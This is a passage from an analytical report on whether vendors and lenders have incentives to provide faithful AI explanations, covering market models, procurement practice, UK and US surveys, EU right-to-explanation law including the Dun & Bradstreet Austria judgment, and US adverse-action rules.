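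*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) divides the motives for manipulating explanations into avoiding liability, promoting beliefs and making money. To avoid liability, a lender might hide discrimination, or the maker of a self-driving car might blame the road for an accident. An organisation that wants stricter immigration rules might explain a model's predictions of which immigrants will integrate well by stressing language skills and leaving out government support. A hiring company might give vague or useless advice to older applicants it does not want to apply again. A company could also make money by advertising a Python course beside an explanation that tells a rejected job applicant to learn Python.

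These cases are hypothetical, and Goethals and colleagues don't estimate how often similar ones occur. The motives also affect faithfulness differently. A lender hiding discrimination has a reason to avoid an accurate explanation, while a company selling Python courses wants whichever explanation brings in the most revenue, which may be an accurate one. Goethals and colleagues mostly discuss providers who choose among explanations that are all technically correct. A product used this way could pass a faithfulness test and still leave out the reason that mattered most to the applicant.

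Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold detail. Martens and colleagues point out that explaining why a card company flagged a transaction could help fraudsters avoid detection, and that explanations can expose private information from the training data. They also describe a credit officer who believes that income is the only good reason for refusing a loan. When the model's explanation lists many other factors, he distrusts the model and ignores its predictions, even though they would improve his lending. The vendor has no misconduct to hide, but an explanation that matched the officer's expectations would have served it better. A vendor can therefore lose sales by giving an accurate explanation that is less plausible.

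There is less evidence for the trade-secret argument. Martens and colleagues cite work suggesting that outsiders could reconstruct a model from enough of its explanations. But in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (2022), Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues knew of no research showing that explanations had exposed a company's secrets or helped a competitor copy its product in practice. Fear of these harms could still affect what companies buy, even if the harms are rare.

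### Two firms that compete on explanations

Mohammadi and colleagues asked how much two competing companies would explain if explanations were free and gave nothing away. In their model, each company sells an AI-based product such as a loan. Customers can see the products' quality and prices, and they prefer more explanation to less. The companies first decide whether to offer explanations, then set quality, then set prices. A customer's benefit from a product is

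V + θq − price − t(1 − ξ) · |x − e|

V is what the customer gains from having any such product, q is the quality of this one and θ is how much the customer values quality. The last term is the loss from a poor explanation. The type of explanation that would serve the customer best is x, the type they receive is e, and t measures how much the mismatch matters. For example, one applicant may want to know which factors counted against them, and another how much more they would need to earn. The amount of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 for none to 1 for a full account. At ξ = 1 the loss disappears, because a full account satisfies everyone.

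If two companies explain their decisions in different ways, each attracts the customers who like its style and can charge them a little more. Full explanations remove that advantage. In some versions of the model, a law requiring them starts a price war in which neither company can cover the cost of quality. Both leave the market, and the customers the law was meant to help have no product to buy.

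Companies free to choose for themselves stop short of full explanations. When customers care mainly about explanations and the companies use different methods, each company chooses

ξ = 1 − 1/(36βt)

where β measures how costly quality is. If βt = 1, they explain about 97%. Withholding the rest saves them no money and protects no secrets, but it keeps their products different enough to support higher prices. When customers care mainly about quality, by contrast, profits are the same whatever the level of explanation, which amounts to indifference.

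Mohammadi and colleagues find that, in general, a mandatory level of explanation set by a well-informed regulator does at least as well as an optional one, so their result is less of a case against regulation than the title suggests. They object to requiring full explanations everywhere. The market's collapse also depends on the two companies being very similar. Real lenders differ in their branches, brands and existing customers, and these differences would soften a price war.

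The model's main limitation for studying faithfulness is that every explanation in it is true. The two companies choose how much to explain, but neither can give a convincing false explanation. The customers also receive the explanations themselves and can switch companies, unlike an applicant whose bank has chosen the software. The model does show that a company may hold back explanations even when it has no misconduct or secrets to hide, so vague explanations alone are poor evidence of either.

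### What might reward accuracy?

Sellers often behave well because they want repeat business. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied agreements that no court enforces, where each side's only protection is the threat to stop dealing with the other. They thought this setup was most realistic for qualities that are hard to measure, such as the taste of a hamburger. Customers notice a bad hamburger, but a bank that does not notice when an AI product gives false reasons will renew its contract.

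Bordt and colleagues argue that a provider of explanations has a reason to be truthful only if the relationship continues and the recipient can test what the provider says. AI vendors and banks often deal with each other for years, while an applicant may approach a bank only once. The lasting relationship is therefore between the vendor and the bank, which both have less to lose from a false explanation than the applicant does.

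Dulleck and colleagues tested several remedies in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Sellers could tell whether a customer needed a basic or a high-quality product, but customers could not. Letting customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference, and letting them verify which product they had received had at best a minor effect. Competition pushed prices down and produced as much trade as possible, but sellers still often supplied less than the customer needed. Making sellers liable for supplying a product good enough for the customer's problem had by far the largest effect.

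Reputation would probably do even less to keep explanations faithful, because participants in the experiment at least found out when a product had failed to solve their problem. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), which discusses language-model services as credence goods, adds that the market increasingly consists of small providers with less reputation to lose. It also notes that large, heavily regulated companies have exploited what their customers could not see, as when carmakers falsified emissions data.

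*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports a simulated market in which language models played both buyers and sellers. Verification failed completely in this market. The sellers set prices that rewarded them for always supplying the cheap treatment, and no buyer approached them. This result is a reason to doubt that publishing test results would be enough.

Liability looks more promising, but the experiment made it unusually strong because its rules prevented a liable seller from supplying too little. A real lender has to weigh the chance of being caught, and in the checking model a $2.5 million penalty has almost no effect if d is close to zero. Martens and colleagues say that people who receive explanations must currently judge the quality for themselves. They support shifting some of that burden to developers, who would have to tell regulators in advance about the risks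 of their explanations.

Finally, a company may need faithful explanations to find mistakes in its own model. Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of a 1990s model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals had sent such patients straight to intensive care, where most survived, and the model had learned from those records to associate asthma with low risk. An explanation that cited only sensible medical factors could have left the error undetected. A lender with a comparable error would lose money on bad loans, so it has a commercial reason to want faithful explanations.

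A lender's reason for wanting faithful explanations applies to the ones its engineers read, and the lender can use a different product for the letters it sends applicants. SHAP and LIME are free, so engineers can investigate a model without buying anything from the vendor that writes the letters. If the engineers' tool could produce equally readable letters at no extra cost, and lenders still chose a less faithful tool for applicants, it would be hard to believe that they were merely indifferent to faithfulness.

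## What do buyers ask for, and what do sellers promise?

An organisation that buys an explanation product can ask whether the explanations are accurate when its staff write the requirements, score the bids and approve the system, and again when other people read the output. Outsiders see little of this, because private lenders rarely publish their software contracts and US regulators keep their examinations of lenders confidential. The evidence comes from surveys, interviews, sales material and people who work in the business.

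### The requirement and the bids

Most explainability requirements in US government contracts look alike, according to *Your "Explainable AI" Requirement Isn't Doing What You Think*, by the consultant raechipera. They require the system to "provide explanations for its outputs that are understandable to end users". This wording is the consultant's own example of a typical clause and does not come from a named tender. The consultant works for a group that builds inherently interpretable systems, which gives them a commercial reason to find fault with the usual clause.

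If the wording is that common, many buyers are asking only for explanations that people can follow. The false account of the $92,000 loan would have met that requirement. A requirement for faithfulness would need a test and a pass mark. For example, a lender could take 1,000 past refusals, change the first factor listed in each explanation to its value for a typical approved applicant, and require the predicted risk to fall in at least 95% of cases. This test would not settle how to treat factors that act jointly, but a product that often named the wrong factor would fail it.

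In raechipera's account, the vendor's proposal has an explainability section offering SHAP, LIME or saliency maps. The evaluators mark the requirement as met, and the agency awards the contract. Six months later, nobody can say why the system denied a particular claim. The consultant blames the requirement, since the vendor supplied what the contract required. Evaluators without technical training are most easily impressed by heat maps, but the map for a misidentified face looks just as professional as the map for a correct match. The typical proposal also doesn't mention that its SHAP values may be estimates.

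The consultant suggests better questions for buyers, such as whether the model itself is interpretable and whether the same input always produces the same output. Buyers would also ask whether the vendor used approximations to calculate the explanations, and whether it can supply a model card, a standard document that describes the training data and where the model fails. These questions would improve many purchases, but they mostly concern the model. A system with a thorough model card and repeatable decisions can still give a false reason for each decision. Only one of the suggested questions tests whether an explanation is accurate, and it applies to language models. Some vendors explain a model's output with attention weights, which show how strongly the model linked different words. The consultant would ask these vendors how closely the weights match the words' actual importance.

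### Explanation tools in UK finance

Explanation methods are routine in British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers. Three-quarters of the firms used AI, and 81% of those, or roughly 70 firms, used some method to explain it. The most popular methods were feature importance, a general ranking of a model's inputs, at 72%, and SHAP at 64%.

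More than half of the firms used at least three methods. A careful firm could compare the methods and investigate when they disagree, but having several could also let a firm pick the explanation it likes best. The explanations can differ widely, as those from LIME and SHAP did in Pratama and Tseng's credit model. The Bank's section on explainability counts the methods but does not cover what firms do about disagreements or whether they test the results. The Bank did ask how firms monitored their models, and 88% of AI users cited accuracy and similar statistics, which measure the quality of predictions.

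Firms rated 62% of their AI uses as of low importance to the business, so many of the explanations probably never affect a customer. The most common type of model, at 32% of uses, was gradient boosting, which usually combines many decision trees. Shapley values can be computed exactly for models built from trees, so raechipera's complaint about undisclosed estimates may apply less to lenders than to buyers of image or language systems.

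AI systems are harder to understand when firms buy them from outside. In 2024, 46% of firms that used AI or planned to said they only partly understood the technology, while 34% said they understood it completely. The Bank attributes the partial understanding largely to the use of models from other companies. These models made up a third of all AI uses and 64% of those in risk and compliance, the department that might be expected to check how the rest of the firm uses AI.

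The Bank of England and the FCA repeated their survey for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Some of the results appear in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own safety assurances. About 100 firms completed the survey, and their answers were self-reported. The assurances also concern whole systems, not explanations specifically, but a firm that trusts a supplier's assurances about the safety of its most important systems probably trusts the systems' explanations too.

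### Who approves the system

In the Bank's 2024 survey, most firms that used AI or planned to held at least three people or groups accountable for it. Senior executives were named by 72% of firms, developers and data scientists by 64%, and the business teams that used the AI by 57%. Any of them could ask for a test of the explanations, but each could assume that another had done so.

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how US lenders test their models for discrimination. Its authors include researchers at Upturn, a civil rights and technology organisation. The study is not about explanation tools, but the law that bans discrimination in lending also requires lenders to give reasons for refusals, and the same regulators examine lenders for both. The interviews are therefore a useful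 guide, though only by analogy, to how a lender might treat a test of its explanations.

Lenders in the study tested for discrimination mainly because examiners would ask about it. One supplier said, "They do it because they're afraid of regulation." A lawyer said that their institution worried more about an unpleasant examination than a lawsuit. This weakens Bordt and colleagues' account, in which a bank shapes its explanations mainly to stop applicants from contesting them. An examiner who asked how a lender had checked the reasons it gave applicants might influence the lender more than thousands of refused applicants would.

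The same fear limits what lenders test. The law prohibits discrimination on several grounds, but one engineer said that firms mostly tested for race and sex and had little interest in learning how to test for the others, because regulators seemed satisfied. If examiners accept refusal letters without checking whether the reasons are accurate, compliance teams probably won't check either.

A regulator can also make a test common by publishing a method. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally do not record applicants' race, so discrimination is hard to measure. In 2014 the CFPB published a paper on estimating race from surnames and addresses. Many interviewees described this method as the industry standard, and one said it was imperfect but everyone could "coalesce around" it. Experts disagree about how to measure faithfulness, but this history suggests that lenders might adopt an imperfect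 test of it if their regulator endorsed one.

Compliance teams advise the business side, which makes the decision. An executive can reject a less discriminatory model as too expensive and accept the legal risk. Modelling teams often refused to give up any performance. One interviewee described a model that scored 0.5 on a measure of how well it separated people who would default from those who would not. Some modellers would reject alternatives that scored 0.49 or 0.48. Yet firms would let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or even 5% as it aged before they retrained it.

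A lender that wanted more faithful reasons might have to switch to a simpler model and accept a small loss of this kind. Modellers like these would refuse, even if they had no objection to accurate letters. Such a lender would buy a more faithful product only if it involved no loss, as we would expect from a buyer indifferent to faithfulness.

A survey of senior bankers also suggests that performance comes first. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* reports on a survey of 300 executives in 31 countries, which the research company FT Longitude ran in June and July 2026. It found that 63% would consider less transparent AI if it performed better, and only 18% had fully working governance processes for their AI models. The transparency question was hypothetical, and SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software, sponsored the research. Transparency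 is also different from faithfulness, and a bank that switches to a more opaque model may need an explanation product more than before.

Financial firms worry about AI they cannot explain. *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of another global survey, lists lack of explainability among the top-ranked risks. A bank with that worry can buy a tool that produces explanations and consider the problem solved. It would test the tool only if it also worried that the explanations might be false.

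Black and colleagues also found that some compliance work is done mostly for show. One interviewee who had worked as both a regulator and an engineer said that many lenders wanted "a credible performance" of searching for a fairer model, which was far from wanting to find one. When a model produces unequal results, lenders often write a memo for the regulator that lists the model's inputs, performance, tests and any rejected alternatives. An explanation product could fill a similar file with charts and reason codes for every decision, whether or not the charts and codes were accurate.

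One lawyer went further and said that testing without a legal requirement could create extra legal risk. That risk could lead a lender to refuse even a free check. The lawyer's comment is the only sign in the interviews of a motive beyond indifference. It comes from one person talking about discrimination, so it shows that the motive is plausible in compliance work but not that it affects purchases of explanation software.

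Some lenders did more than the minimum. A few interviewees described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest among those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. Some said that vague rules had given them room to try better methods. The sample included nobody from smaller lenders, though, and people who work in compliance may have made their employers sound more careful than they were. The CFPB has since removed liability for unjustified unequal outcomes from its lending rule, so the fear that drove much of this testing may have faded.

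Before lenders build or approve a model, their reviewers check whether each input is "intuitively related to credit worthiness". Some keep green, yellow and red lists of inputs that they allow, question or ban. This screening makes a faithful reason more likely to sound sensible to the applicant. It also makes a false reason harder to notice, because every input that could appear in the letter has already been judged plausible.

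### What the sellers promise

*Explainable AI in Credit Risk*, an article by the lending technology vendor ezbob, recommends using SHAP to explain models built with XGBoost, a popular type of gradient boosting. It says this combination comes within two points of the best black-box models on the Gini coefficient, which measures how well a model ranks risky borrowers above safe ones, "while meeting every current regulatory standard". The article attributes the two-point figure to recent research that it does not name.

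Even if the figure is correct, it is not evidence that the explanations are correct. SHAP analyses a finished model without changing its predictions, so the two points measure the difference between XGBoost and other models. If a lender replaced the SHAP values with randomly chosen reasons, the Gini coefficient would stay the same.

ezbob also offers a commercial argument for good explanations. An applicant who learns exactly why the lender refused them, and what would have to change, is "a recoverable customer". This gives lenders a reason to care about accuracy, since an applicant who follows bad advice and gets a second refusal may not come back. But SHAP values do not show what would have to change, so a lender would have to test the advice by running the model again. ezbob's article does not mention such a test or give a figure for how often its advice would work.

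The article discloses more of LIME's limitations. It states that LIME relies on a surrogate model and that small changes in the data can shift the explanation, so it recommends SHAP for important decisions about individuals. But it does not mention that even a stable surrogate can misrepresent the original model.

Surrogates are a particular concern when the vendor cannot inspect the model it is explaining. A surrogate needs only the model's inputs and predictions, so a vendor can build one for another company's system without seeing how that system works. A vendor that uses a surrogate may still have access to the model, however, since H2O.ai's software fits surrogates to models it built itself. In both cases, the buyer needs to know that the reasons describe an imitation of the model and how often the imitation's predictions match the model's. For LIME, ezbob's article discloses that the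 reasons describe an imitation but not how often the predictions match.

Marketing language can also make very different products sound alike. ezbob writes that lenders must design explainability into their models from the start. raechipera says almost the same thing, but concludes that agencies should buy models that need no separate explanation. ezbob means that SHAP should run as part of the scoring system, which is still a post-hoc explanation, however early the lender plans for it. A tender that asked for "built-in" explainability would attract both products and give the evaluators no way to tell them apart.

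Other vendors make claims that a customer could check. Using a sample of refusals, a bank could ask Upstart to show how it matches reasons to applicants' figures, or ask Zest AI to demonstrate its exact Shapley calculations. A promise to meet every regulatory standard is harder to rely on, because regulators decide whether a lender complies. Black and colleagues note that US fair lending law covers lenders but not companies that only sell credit scores. If a seller's assurance is wrong, the lender has to answer to the examiner.

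Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) are harsher in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, where they say that new AI laws have prompted companies to market "half-baked" explanation and governance products. They say this in passing and don't name a product or cite a test, so it is best read as the opinion of researchers and lawyers who know the field. Their technical argument is more useful. They say that every explanation method can fail in several ways, and that each use needs its own development and continuous evaluation. By that standard, even a product based on a good method is unfinished until someone has evaluated it on the buyer's model.

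ezbob does recommend continuous monitoring, but mainly of the model. Its proposed system tracks whether the importance of each input stays stable, how well the model predicts, and whether outcomes differ between groups. These checks would help a lender notice that borrowers or the economy had changed. They could all look normal if the product had been giving the wrong reasons since its first day.

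Chung and colleagues also ask whom an explanation is for, since an expert and an ordinary applicant need different levels of detail. ezbob's answer is to give applicants a plain-language explanation based on SHAP values, and to give validators and regulators charts of how the model behaves across all applicants. A lender that did this would base its letters on the same method its engineers use, rather than a less faithful one, so if the engineers corrected a fault in the SHAP values, the letters would improve too. But a person or program still has to turn the values into sentences, and the explanation of the $92,000 loan went wrong at that step. Engineers who look only at the values would miss such a mistake, and applicants, who see only the sentences, could not check them against the values.

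## What do right-to-explanation laws require, and who tests the answers?

Three European Union laws now entitle people to an explanation of certain automated decisions. The oldest is Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When a company makes an important, fully automated decision about someone, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this phrase created a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that it did. The company's explanation in that case appears to have been false.

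### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in the judgment as CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, arguing that because of trade secrecy it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

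Dun & Bradstreet had told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand the score. The ruling became final, and CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused, saying Dun & Bradstreet had met its obligation, although the company had given her no new information since losing the case.

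CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which saw clear signs that the company's account was factually wrong. The information she had received, including the score, showed that her credit standing was very good, yet she had been refused because she was assessed as unable to pay €10 a month.

The mismatch became apparent because the explanation did not fit the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had reported a low score and attributed it to, say, frequent changes of address, CK would have had no reason to doubt the explanation, whether or not her addresses had affected the score.

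The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert listed the personal data the company had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. With these, CK could recalculate her own score. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. This list would make cheating much harder, because a company that invented a formula to fit one customer's score would struggle to make it fit a year of other people's scores as well.

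The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can tell whether it is accurate. The court reasoned that otherwise any company could give incorrect information and the right would be useless.

### What the CJEU decided

The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a specific result. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must give an explanation even if its system is complicated. If the real assessment of CK differed from the one described to her, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the real one.

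The words "actually applied" amount to a requirement of faithfulness. An explanation that attributes a refusal to factors the model did not use fails to describe the procedure actually applied, however clear it is. A product that explains a surrogate model would also need some evidence that the surrogate works the same way as the original.

But the CJEU did not clearly give CK a way to check the explanation. It considered the Vienna court's question about accuracy together with two others about content, and in its answer it did not say whether the recipient must be able to verify the explanation. The nearest passage concerns the accuracy of the personal data, which people can check under a separate part of Article 15. CK can therefore find out whether Dun & Bradstreet has the wrong address for her, but she has no equally clear right to evidence that its explanation is true.

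The CJEU rejected Austria's rule that people generally have no right of access where it would compromise a trade secret. If a company believes an explanation would reveal such a secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. But a company that sends a convincing false explanation and makes no secrecy claim may never have to show an official how its system works.

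The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. CK might learn, for example, that two more years at the same address would have got her the contract. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, and it is easier to test than a list of weighted factors because running the system once more with the changed data shows whether it is true. A company could still pick the true statement least likely to cause it trouble. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. If CK's file wrongly listed an unpaid bill, a true statement about her address would not reveal the error.

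Under an earlier CJEU judgment, a European company that sells scores can owe the explanation itself. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023 and named after a German credit agency, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that this applies when another company "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to offer a contract. Without that rule, the mobile operator could have said that it didn't know how the score worked, and Dun & Bradstreet could have said that it had made no decision.

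### Two newer rights

The second right is in Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. Borrowers can ask for a "clear and comprehensible" explanation of how the lender assessed their creditworthiness, including the logic and risks of any automated processing and its effect on the decision. The SmarterArticles blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) notes that they can also give their own view, ask for a human to intervene and request a review.

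The directive covers more decisions than the GDPR does. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that automated processing only has to be "involved" in the assessment, so a lender can't avoid the duty to explain by having an employee approve each refusal. The directive also requires lenders to use accurate information about the borrower's finances, but it doesn't explicitly require the explanation to be accurate.

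The third right, in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, covers decisions that a company or public body makes based on output from a high-risk AI system, in areas such as hiring, insurance and credit. The person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system, not the vendor, must provide them. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring.

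Article 86 matters most where a person makes the final decision with help from AI, because the GDPR already covers most fully automated decisions. Suppose a recruiter rejects a candidate after looking at an AI ranking. The recruiter might truthfully say that the ranking was one of three things they considered, and that the candidate lacked experience. It is debatable whether the employer must also explain why the system ranked the candidate low. If not, the employer could comply without buying an explanation product.

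The start date is also uncertain. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026 and is in a different chapter from those duties, so it is unclear whether the delay covers it. If it doesn't, employers must already give candidates explanations, but vendors don't have to supply instructions for interpreting their systems' output until at least December 2027.

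| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy or only clarity?** | Both: the procedure "actually applied", in plain language | Clarity; accuracy at most implied | Clarity; accuracy at most implied |
| **Who can demand it?** | Anyone subject to an important, fully automated decision | Borrowers whose credit assessment involved automated processing | People significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system |
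| **Who can inspect the model?** | Data protection authorities, and courts in a dispute | National authorities | Market surveillance authorities, who can obtain source code |
| **What is the penalty?** | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Set by each country | Set by each country |

The CJEU's reading of the GDPR may well influence how the other two laws are interpreted, though no judgment has yet settled this. Górski treats the GDPR as an important guide to the directive because the two use similar language. An explanation of a credit assessment's "logic" should also presumably describe the logic actually used.

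The United States has no general right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Colorado re-enacted its AI law in May 2026 as SB 26-189, which will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027. Federal law on credit denials is older and more explicit about accuracy.

### Do the laws ask for the right thing?

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) reads Article 86 as requiring faithfulness, though the article doesn't use the word. On this reading, an explanation must name every input that influenced the output and no others, but it need not give the model's full rationale. It must also be short and stable. These requirements are hard to meet together when a model gives some weight to every input.

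Sovrano and colleagues then scored ten explanation methods against the Act. SHAP came first for Article 86, with full marks for faithfulness, while LIME scored two out of five on both faithfulness measures that Article 86 requires. The researchers started with estimates by ChatGPT and changed all of them, using published research and expert judgement. They did not run the methods on a model to see which explanations were accurate. They warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance, and they gave SHAP its top mark on the assumption that it is calculated exactly. A vendor could still be tempted to quote that mark in a bid, although it wouldn't show whether the vendor's own software was accurate.

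In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), the legal scholars Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen argue that post-hoc explanations do not give lawmakers what they want, because a second system produces a rationale for the first system's decision without revealing how the first system reached it. *An Uninterpretable Right* calls explanation rights a reassuring but misleading response to a deep mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. According to SmarterArticles, a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most of the literature meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so.

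Górski calls the current approach a "regulatory fiction", meaning that companies comply on paper while consumers gain nothing they can use. A bank might tell an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection, or that income generally carries half the weight in its model. The statement about income could be true of the model as a whole and still mislead an applicant whom the bank rejected over their credit history. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only overall weights of this kind. Disclosing only those weights would probably not satisfy the CJEU today, because its 2025 judgment ties the explanation to a specific result.

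Górski thinks companies should justify their decisions instead. A judge justifies a ruling by giving the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, and doesn't have to provide a record of the brain activity behind it. Górski thinks a bank that refuses an applicant should likewise set out the facts about the applicant, the relevant rules and contract terms, and the reasoning that leads to the refusal.

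This would be easier to read, but it could make faithfulness matter less. An appeal court can overturn a judgment if the reasons don't support it. Banks have much more freedom to refuse a loan, so a bank could justify almost any refusal with many sensible-sounding reasons, including ones that played no part in it. The proposal would work better if banks also had to publish their criteria. If a bank's policy was to refuse anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of their income, an applicant could check the stated reason with a calculator.

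Górski suggests that a language model could write these justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools. A similar design produced the false account of the $92,000 applicant's loan. He recognises that language models make things up and proposes adding a layer of logical rules, but rules that only checked whether the argument made sense would miss that kind of mistake.

### What a true explanation leaves out

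The CJEU says the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people contest a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) shows that popular explanation methods are poorly suited to this even when their output is accurate.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 20%, and its model predicts a 35% risk for one applicant. LIME correctly shows that the model would have predicted a lower risk if she had asked for a larger loan. That looks like a mistake, and it probably means the model is wrong about some similar applicants. But her true risk, given everything the lender knows, might be 30%. The refusal would then be right by the lender's own standard, and she would have no grounds for overturning it.

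Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to counterfactuals and to Anchors, a method that looks for a short rule under which the model nearly always gives the same decision. A surprising explanation can show an error somewhere near the applicant's case, but not that the decision in that case was wrong. This holds even when the applicant is right about what should matter.

They propose three kinds of evidence that would help more. The simplest is proof that the lender used a wrong fact, plus a run of the model showing that the correct fact would have changed the decision. Another is relevant information that the model didn't use, such as the drafts a student can show after software flags their work as cheating.

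The third compares the lender's model with others it could have built. Lenders often have many models that fit their data equally well but disagree about individual applicants. If the lender's model is effectively a random pick from these, then

chance of a wrong decision ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

For example, suppose 70 out of 100 such models would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve. A model picked at random then has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant, because 30 models are wrong if refusal is correct and 70 are wrong if approval is correct. The lender would have to train the extra models to measure this disagreement.

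Two of these three require more than a list of reasons. To prove that a wrong fact mattered, an applicant needs a copy of the lender's data and some way to try other values. The GDPR provides the first, and the CJEU's suggestion about changed data partly provides the second. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to all three kinds of evidence.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model could treat a random sample of other people. Suppose an applicant knows that a lender uses decision trees, and receives exact SHAP values for her own refusal. If the trees can be any depth, the values rule out no pattern of decisions about those other people. She could not use them to argue, for example, that the lender treats similar people inconsistently.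 Counterfactual explanations have the same weakness when nothing limits how sharply the model's output can change.

These explanations become informative once the recipient knows that the model is simple enough, for instance because its trees are shallow. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest supplying information about the model's stability alongside the explanation. None of the three European provisions expressly requires this. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that each explanation come with a card stating its limitations. Vendors could supply the cards with the instructions for use that the AI Act will require. Buyers could also compare the cards before choosing a product.

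### Who tests the answers?

One reply to the critics is that the law already requires faithful explanations and only enforcement is missing. For the GDPR, the wording of the 2025 judgment and CK's experience both support this. She won a final ruling in 2019, but the city responsible for enforcing it accepted the same explanation that the court had rejected. More than five years after that ruling, the CJEU was still explaining to the Vienna court what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her. Few people would pursue a case for that long when €10 a month was at stake.

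Legal disputes have mostly concerned how much a company must reveal. In the cases Górski reviews, people demanded source code, algorithms or scoring formulas, and courts generally allowed companies to describe the data and main factors while keeping the details secret. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, a study of cases across the EU, likewise discusses the scope of the right, the content of the explanation, and how to balance the right against other interests. A court can find an explanation detailed enough even if nobody has checked it against the system.

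Officials have the power to make that comparison. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can obtain any information they need from a company, and the AI Act lets market surveillance authorities obtain source code. Source code alone would not be enough, because a model's behaviour also depends on the numbers it learned from data, so an authority would need to run the model. None of the three provisions requires anyone to do so routinely, whereas New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

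A company's incentive to check its tool depends less on the maximum fine than on the fine it expects an authority to impose and whether it expects anyone to look. A high maximum therefore does not make up for rare inspections. Take the earlier formula for when a check pays for itself, with a 40% chance that the tool is unfaithful and a check that costs €50,000. If the company expected the GDPR's €20 million fine, checking would pay even if the chance of being caught were only about one in 160. If it expected a fine of €200,000, checking would pay only if that chance were above 62%.

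Górski argues that legal requirements are one of the main reasons organisations adopt rules on explainability, and that organisations are much less motivated to do so without them. He cites a survey on AI in legal work in which effectiveness took priority over explanation. If he is right, these laws will create much of the demand for explanation products in Europe, and enforcers' checks will influence which products companies buy.

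Under existing law, a data protection authority could give companies a reason to pay for faithful explanations. It could ask a scoring company for a few hundred explanations the company has already sent and test them against the company's system.

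## What happened in US lending, where reasons must be accurate?

US officials have examined how lenders choose the reasons they send to refused applicants. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to specific reasons, and the official commentary to Regulation B, the CFPB rule that implements the Act, requires those reasons to be accurate. If a legal duty of accuracy were enough to make companies check their explanations, US lenders should be checking theirs.

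### A duty of accuracy without a method

The commentary says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". That is more explicit than anything in the three European laws, but neither the regulation nor the commentary says how to identify those factors. A lender may compare the applicant with either of two groups, or use another method that gives substantially similar results (Blattner and Spiess, 2023, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*). The commentary discourages giving more than about four reasons, and the notice need not say whether the applicant scored too high or too low on any of them.

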